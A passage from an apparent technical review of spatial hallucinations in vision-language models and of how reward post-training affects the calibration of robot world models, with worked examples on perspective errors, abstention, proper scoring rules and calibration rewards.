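They explain that such remedies bring the answer closer to the image, when the image itself is misleading. Suppose one lamp hangs half a metre above the camera at a distance of 2 metres, and another hangs one metre above it at 6 metres. With a focal length of 500 pixels, the first appears 125 pixels above the centre of the picture and the second 83. A model that describes the picture faithfully will say the first lamp is higher, although the second is. The same problem arises with questions about which way an object faces and questions asked from another viewpoint.

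LLaVA-1.5, the only model that all four remedies supported, is a weak test of this idea because a model that performs at chance may have little spatial knowledge for any remedy to bring out. Newer models provide better evidence. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered pairs of objects from angles that made their relative size in the image contradict their real size. GPT-5.4 gave the answer that matched the image 61.1 per cent of the time and the true answer 15.6 per cent of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 68.4 and 22.6 per cent. In an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes could easily detect which object looked larger but could hardly detect which one was larger.

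The same team found the effect in photographs without measuring anything. They asked GPT-5-mini to compare the sizes of the same two objects from different viewpoints. For 30 of 35 pairs of objects, the model contradicted itself, each time favouring the object that looked bigger. Real size does not depend on viewpoint, so in each case at least one of the contradictory answers must be false.

*Geo3R* supplies the missing geometry at the moment of answering:

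1. The vision-language model names the objects that matter and marks them in the image.
2. Separate networks estimate each object's depth and orientation, and the camera's focal length and tilt. From these, a program computes positions in 3D, with one axis aligned to gravity.
3. The program also converts positions into each object's own frame of reference. If a chair faces the camera, a lamp to its right in the picture is on the chair's left.
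4. The results go into the prompt as short text cards, and the model answers the question.

The test covers 18 tasks with 17,493 questions, and random guessing would score 41.7 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with *Geo3R* |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 65.9% | – |

All the questions are multiple choice with no option to decline, so any wrong answer counts here as a hallucination. Gemini 3 Flash gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers, and Qwen3-VL-8B about a quarter fewer.

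The improvement comes almost entirely from the cards. When Wang and colleagues removed the image at the last step, average accuracy fell by only about 1.6 points, and on one of the three benchmarks Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better without it. The cards don't make the model's own perception of the scene more accurate, and the model will repeat any error in the estimated depth as fact. On depth ordering, which Qwen3-VL-8B already did well, the cards reduced accuracy from 95.0 to 90.8 per cent.

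### Building geometry into the model

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAlign*, give a vision-language model the internal features of VGGT, the 3D foundation model behind *Geometry Forcing*. Earlier methods took features from one deep layer. Liu and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the question. Features from layer 12 were better for planning a route, and features from layer 20 were better for judging direction. In their method, a small network therefore picks two of VGGT's last 12 layers for each patch of the image, and the model adds the resulting geometric feature $\hat F$ to its own visual feature $Q$:

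$$\hat Q = Q + W\hat F$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. On VSI-Bench, a test with more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor scenes, the model scored 71.4. A version with the same training data but no geometric features scored 66.8, one with a single deep layer 69.3, and one that averaged all 12 layers 70.5. Geometric features helped most with absolute distance, where the score rose from 49.6 to 59.8, and hardly at all with the size of objects. Most of the model's lead over other systems comes from its 460,000 training examples, since even the version without geometry beat all of them.

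None of these figures is a hallucination rate. VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numerical answers that are close and no credit for declining to answer. ScanQA, another of the paper's tests, scores answers by how many words they share with a reference answer, so "left of the door" would earn most of the credit even if the correct answer were "right of the door".

*GeoWorld-VLM* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a video world model as the teacher instead. The frozen world model receives an image and a random camera movement, and training makes the vision-language model's visual features more similar to the world model's internal features. Gemma 4's accuracy on a combined set of spatial questions rose from 61.7 to 65.5 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions reached 62.7 per cent and alignment with the image network DINO reached 64.4, so the world model added about one point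 over the best alternative.

This study, too, measured only accuracy. In one of its question sets, models judge whether a written statement is true of an image, so counting how often a model accepted a false statement would have given a hallucination rate. On that set, the second model tested, InternVL3.5-2B, reached 80.3 per cent accuracy with the world model as teacher and 83.6 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

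### Correct counts and contradictory answers

A model can also have the right information in its features and still make a false statement. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested this with objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, shown from two opposite sides. The task was to count the blocks of each colour, and one wrong count made the whole answer wrong. Thirty people were given one object each, and 28 of them answered correctly. The 16 models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best of them answered correctly for 7.2 per cent of objects.

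Fine-tuning on 800 such objects raised one model's score, that of Qwen3.5-27B, from 3.0 to 68.6 per cent. But when asked which colours were most common, the fine-tuned model answered correctly from the images only 35.0 per cent of the time, compared with 74.2 per cent when given its own counts as text. Even for objects it had counted perfectly, it answered correctly from the images only 40.8 per cent of the time. A lower hallucination rate on one type of question therefore did not carry over to another question about the same fact.

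Before fine-tuning, a probe could recover the exact counts from the image features for 65.0 per cent of objects, while the model's own figure was 3.0 per cent. This resembles the third sense of drift, in which the model has a correct representation but misuses it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the probe was trained on this task and the model was not.

The study also tested models without the images. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, a model still scored 100 per cent by always choosing the third option. Accuracy can therefore overstate how much a model uses the scene, especially when a test doesn't shuffle its options.

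### Hidden objects and permission to abstain

In *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted false spatial claims by multimodal models. They took photographs of grouped objects, such as a ring of chairs, covered part of each photograph with a black rectangle, and asked the models whether the rectangle hid at least one more object. The original photograph shows the correct answer. In 1,170 of the 1,672 pictures, the rectangle covered only background.

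| | Claims a hidden object that isn't there | Misses a hidden object |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| Average of eight models | 39.3% | 5.9% |

GPT-5.6-Terra missed hidden objects no more often than people did, but it reported nonexistent ones about 30 times as often. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. The models seem to extend the visible pattern past the point where it ends. The wording of the question is not the main cause of the false reports. On blank images with a black rectangle, two of the three models tested never claimed a hidden object, and the third did so in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent on photographs.

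The models answered in free text and could have said they didn't know, although the overall error rate counts that answer as a mistake. Judging from the published rates, almost none did.

Zhang and colleagues offered "cannot determine" as an answer option. In some of their scenes, another object blocked the view of the target, so questions about its position, depth or size were unanswerable. GPT-5.4 correctly declined 21.1 per cent of these questions, and Gemini 3 Flash 51.4 per cent. GPT-4o did best at 63.6 per cent, but had the lowest accuracy on answerable questions.

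Remedies involved the same trade-off. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check first whether the target was visible raised correct refusals from 8.4 to 30.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2 to 54.7 per cent. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved both. On questions with a misleading perspective, it nearly eliminated answers that followed the image, which had made up 65.6 per cent of responses. But the fine-tuned model declined to answer 86.2 per cent of these questions and answered only 13.8 per cent correctly, up from 3.8, so $f$ fell nearly to zero while $c$ rose by 10 points.

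Giving the model more evidence improved $c$ more. A second picture from a better angle raised correct answers to the misleading questions from 25 to 51 per cent. Adding a depth map to the original picture raised them only to 33 per cent and also increased the answers that followed the misleading image. *Geo3R* may have avoided this by computing heights and directions for the model instead of leaving it to interpret raw depth. A model would still have to recognise when it needs the second picture. GPT-5.4 chose the most informative of five views 70.9 per cent of the time when asked to do only that. When it first had to decide whether its current view was sufficient, it either answered correctly or asked for the right view in only 28.5 per cent of cases.

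## Whether alignment makes models less confident when they are wrong

A video generator that moves the camera through a closed door has to draw something behind it, whereas a language model asked what is there can output "I don't know." One measure of the video generator's confidence in an event is how often the event appears across many rollouts from the same image and actions. A model can also output an explicit estimate, such as a map of how likely each part of the frame is to be wrong.

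### Calibration and proper scoring rules

To measure calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, researchers sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

An ECE of zero does not make a forecast useful. If 60 per cent of all grasps hold, a model that gives every grasp a 60 per cent chance of holding has an ECE of zero, but its forecasts don't distinguish the grasps that will hold from those that will fail.

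A scoring rule judges single forecasts. Let $q$ be the forecast probability of an event, and let $a$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two common rules, for which lower is better, are

$$S_{\log} = -a\ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q), \qquad S_{\text{Brier}} = (a-q)^2$$

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, but they treat confident errors differently. If a model gives an event a 99 per cent probability and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is close to its maximum of 1. The log score is 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) and has no upper limit.

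Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and remains no matter how much a model learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and they link it closely to hallucination.

### A grasp that holds 60 per cent of the time

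Suppose a gripper closes on a bowl, and success depends on friction that the camera can't show. From the same image and commands, the real grasp holds 60 per cent of the time. The pretrained model is calibrated, so the grasp also holds in 60 per cent of its rollouts. Post-training then gives a rollout a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded outcome and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$.

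A rollout in which the grasp holds earns 0.6 on average, and one in which it slips earns 0.4. The optimum multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$p^*(\text{holds}) = \frac{0.6\,e^{6}}{0.6\,e^{6} + 0.4\,e^{4}} \approx 0.92$$

| Model | Rollouts in which the grasp holds | Accuracy | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 60% | 52% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded, $\beta = 1$ | 65% | 53% | 0.68 |
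| Rewarded, $\beta = 0.5$ | 69% | 54% | 0.69 |
| Rewarded, $\beta = 0.1$ | 92% | 58% | 1.05 |
| Rewarded, $\beta = 0.05$ | 99% | 60% | 1.77 |

If the model shows the grasp holding with probability $p$, its accuracy is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$. Accuracy is therefore highest when the model always shows the likelier outcome. The log loss rises because the model with $\beta = 0.1$ assigns a probability of only 8 per cent to a slip that happens 40 per cent of the time.

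The share of false rollouts falls from 48 to 42 per cent. False slips fall from 24 to 5 per cent of all rollouts, but false successes rise from 24 to 37 per cent. When the real grasp slips, the model now shows it holding 92 per cent of the time, up from 60. The reward favours whichever outcome is more common, so if the grasp held only 40 per cent of the time, the same training would make the model show most real successes as slips.

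The harm arises only when the model's inputs don't determine the outcome. If this grasp always held, shifting probability towards holding would improve both accuracy and log loss. The formula also keeps the relative odds of two futures the same if their expected rewards are equal. Rewards based on image error favour futures that are close, on average, to everything that might have happened, so they lower the probability of unusual but real outcomes.

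### Objectives that keep both outcomes

*GroundedDream*, by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem in principle by matching the distribution of generated outcomes to the real one. Suppose a held bowl ends 10 centimetres higher than a dropped one, and one of these outcomes has a real probability of 60 per cent. If the model generates that outcome with probability $p$, the Wasserstein distance between generated and real heights is $10\,|p - 0.6|$ centimetres. This distance is 3.2 centimetres when $p$ is 92 per cent and zero only when $p$ is 60 per cent.

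A reward based on a proper score also has its optimum at 60 per cent, and the KL penalty then pulls towards the same value because the pretrained model already gave it. But a proper score applies to a probability, and a single video doesn't contain one, so the developer would have to estimate it from many rollouts or have the model output it separately.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes the collapse and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. Its remedy is to divide the reward for each outcome by the model's probability of that outcome, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the grasp example, the expected rewards, 0.6 and 0.4, equal the correct probabilities. This works because the reward is given only for an exact match. Sampling in proportion to an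 image-quality score would not give calibrated probabilities.

### What studies of post-trained world models measure

The main results of *RLVR-World* and *GroundedDream* measure how close predictions are to recordings, how well the model ranks actions, and how well it estimates success rates. They do not include a calibration score.

*FutureWorlds* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidate futures for each recording during training. Its search penalises a candidate for choosing symbols that other candidates have already used, because near-identical candidates give GRPO little to compare. The penalty affects only which candidates the search selects, and the reward is still closeness to the one recorded future. On three robot datasets, the full system's LPIPS was 9 to 21 per cent lower than the best competitor's. The main comparison uses three measures of image similarity,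 so it also leaves untested whether the trained model still gives realistic probabilities to other outcomes.

The best-of-100 comparison in *RLVR-World* is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of spread. The original model overtook the rewarded one, a result that Wu and colleagues note is similar to earlier findings on language models. But a wide spread helps in such a test even if the probabilities are wrong, so the result is weak evidence about calibration.

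The same study also has evidence that reward training can improve calibration. The original model often repeated itself, which means it was badly calibrated before any reward, and reward training largely removed the repetition. The grasp example, by contrast, starts from a perfectly calibrated model. When a pretrained model strongly favours a false outcome, a reward for accuracy can improve both accuracy and calibration.

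Estimated success rates give a rough check on calibration. In the *GroundedDream* test that moved the bowl, the average gap between estimated and simulated success rates across the four conditions fell from 20 to 6 percentage points, so the aligned model was less overconfident about success overall. But a model can get the rate right and still show success from the wrong starting positions.

### World models that report their own uncertainty

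Some researchers train a separate estimate of confidence. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, attach a small network, or probe, to a robot video model. The probe receives the model's internal features, the action and an error threshold $\varepsilon$. For each element of the predicted latent, it outputs the probability that the error is at most $\varepsilon$:

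$$\hat q = P\big(|\hat x - x| \le \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the predicted value and $x$ the recorded one. Training with the Brier score and training with the log score gave almost the same calibration. A decoder turns the estimates into a heat map over the video. In one example, a green object appears from nowhere in the gripper, and the map marks it as uncertain.

The ECE was 0.073 on 83 test recordings from DROID, a varied robot dataset. The researchers also filmed 50 real robot runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. The ECE on these runs was 0.10, so calibration held up fairly well.

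The estimates are less good at locating errors. On DROID, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.15, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Most parts of a video have small errors, so a probe can have a low ECE by giving high confidence almost everywhere. In a separate comparison, the probe reached −0.36, while the variance among several generated videos had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, so repeated sampling was slightly more informative, but it takes much more computation. Calibration also depended on how the model generated the estimates. With diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, the ECE rose to 0.33, mainly because the probe became underconfident. Mei and colleagues suspect the method's recurrence is responsible.

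The probe doesn't correct the video. The researchers block its training signal from reaching the generator. PSNR was 18.6 dB with the probe and 18.4 dB without it. A planner would get a warning about the green object, which would still appear in the video.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ConfAL-WM*, use a similar probe to guide further training of a robot world model with 2.3 billion parameters. The probe estimates which tasks the model predicts badly, and the researchers take more recordings from those tasks. They can also give risky frames and patches more weight in the loss:

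$$w = 1 + \lambda\,\tilde r$$

where $\tilde r$ is the rescaled probability of a large error. They evaluate the retrained model on image reconstruction, scene consistency, plausibility and robot trajectories, so the experiment tests whether confidence helps to choose training data, not whether training improves confidence. The probe was also trained on a different version of the model from the one that results. Post-training changes both a model's features and its errors, so a developer would need to retest the probe afterwards, and probably refit it.

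Uncertainty can also be part of the prediction itself. Arapin, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction*, train a network to output a predicted value $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each part of the next frame. The loss is the log score for a Gaussian distribution, which, apart from a constant, is

$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

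For a given $\mu$, the expected loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error, so predicting too small a variance raises the expected loss. A diffusion model then fills in the uncertain regions, such as a surface that comes into view as the camera moves, and keeps the rest close to $\mu$. The variance map describes aleatoric uncertainty, so errors that come from missing knowledge may not show up in it.

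"Calibration" sometimes has a looser meaning in this literature. In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) write ten more specific versions of a text prompt and generate ten videos from each. They attribute the spread between versions to the vagueness of the original prompt, and the spread among videos from the same version to the model's missing knowledge. They call the resulting measure calibrated because higher uncertainty goes with lower similarity to the true video, which is a rank correlation rather than a match between probabilities and frequencies. Like the variance between seeds, this measure misses errors that every sample shares. For example, when asked for a video of a man named Jeff Einstein, the model showed Albert Einstein.

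For a robot, the split by source would also be misleading. Two videos of the same grasp may differ because the real outcome is random, even if the model has learned everything it could.

### Diversity and confidence in other generative models

Researchers have studied the effect of rewards on diversity more closely in image generators. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the reward can keep rising while quality and diversity fall. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) says that most existing methods overlook this problem. According to *ReNFT* (2026), repeatedly reinforcing a generator's own high-reward samples concentrates probability on a few kinds of output, and a KL penalty can restore the others but limits the reward the model can reach. *WorldCompass* and *WorldReward* also reinforce a generator's own samples, so they face the same risk.

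A model's limits can add to the loss of diversity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tested a reward for valid outputs on bigram models, which choose each symbol from the previous one alone. With $\beta = 0.02$, 99.6 per cent of outputs were valid, but the models produced very few different ones. Their average divergence from the target distribution was 5.86. The bigram model closest to the target had a divergence of 0.95, but only 43 per cent of its outputs were valid, so these simple models could not be both reliable and diverse.

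*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that GRPO improved a language model's accuracy but also made it more confident in its wrong answers. The paper attributes this partly to GRPO assigning the same advantage to every token in an answer, regardless of which tokens mattered. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO narrowed the gap between the probabilities the model assigned to correct and incorrect answers, which made confidence a weaker sign of correctness.

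*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reward-based training reduced the variety of answers even to questions the model had not solved. If world models behave the same way, post-training could reduce the variance between seeds that Hansen and Wang use as a warning signal. The samples would agree more often, including when they are all wrong.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

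In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this overconfidence to how developers grade models. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, declining never scores better than guessing, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use such grading. Some tests, such as the uncertainty questions in *HalluWorld*, do give credit for admitting ignorance.

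They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability $q$ of being correct then has an expected score of

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q > t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2), so answering with 60 per cent confidence scores −0.6 on average, and declining is better.

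Pretraining has no such bias towards guessing. If a language model gave too much probability overall to its more likely outputs, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its cross-entropy loss, an average log score. OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

They also prove that a calibrated pretrained model must make errors on facts it can't learn. Similarly, the calibrated model in the grasp example shows the wrong outcome in 48 per cent of its rollouts. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that any one rollout is true, but it allows a planner that samples many rollouts to estimate how reliable they are.

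### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a language model to give an answer and a confidence $q$. The reward subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward for correctness:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being correct, the best report is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and by reporting its confidence honestly.

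The log score would not work here. At $p = 0.6$, the expected reward with honest confidence would be $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$. A model would earn more, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. A world model trained with that reward could generate an impossible video and correctly label it as false.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs to make the evidence incomplete, then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

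| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, then a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, then a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

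With the correctness reward alone, the expected calibration error (ECE) equaled the share of wrong answers on both tests, as expected from a model that reports almost complete confidence every time. Its calibration on HotpotQA improved only because more of its answers were right. The calibration reward reduced ECE on HotpotQA to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about one point, but ECE remained large on the other datasets.

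Changing the reward mattered more than prompting the model to think about its uncertainty, which reduced the ECE of the correctness-trained model only from 0.37 to 0.34. Newer work builds on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from a correctness reward, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier reward with one based on entropy.

### What predicted scenes would require

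To use such a reward on video, developers would have to define what counts as a correct prediction. No generated video matches a recording pixel for pixel, so they would need a program that detects events, such as the bowl leaving the table. Any bias in the detector would also bias the model's confidence estimates. For example, a model calibrated to the slightly lenient classifier used to test *GroundedDream* would overstate the probability of success.

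The confidence also has to refer to an event that matters to the planner. A map like that of Mei and colleagues gives a probability for each small region. If a grasp covers 50 regions and each is 98 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all 50 are right is 98 per cent if the errors always occur together, but only 36 per cent if they are independent.

Even a calibrated confidence score may not be enough for planning, because a robot that should prepare for two outcomes needs samples that include both. The reward used by Damani and colleagues still favours the single most likely answer. A world model trained this way could show the bowl rising, with a confidence of 60 per cent, and never show it slipping.

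The probe's training data would need to include enough failures. A probe trained only on expert recordings could learn that nearly every grasp holds, and be well calibrated on similar recordings but poorly calibrated when a weak policy controls the robot. Results on other datasets suggest caution, particularly for probes, whose ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.38 outside HotpotQA.

Researchers could test the effect of post-training directly in a simulator. They could fix the image and the commands, vary the hidden friction at random, and run the same grasp a few hundred times. They could then compare how often the grasp holds in the simulator with how often it holds in the world model's rollouts, before and after post-training.
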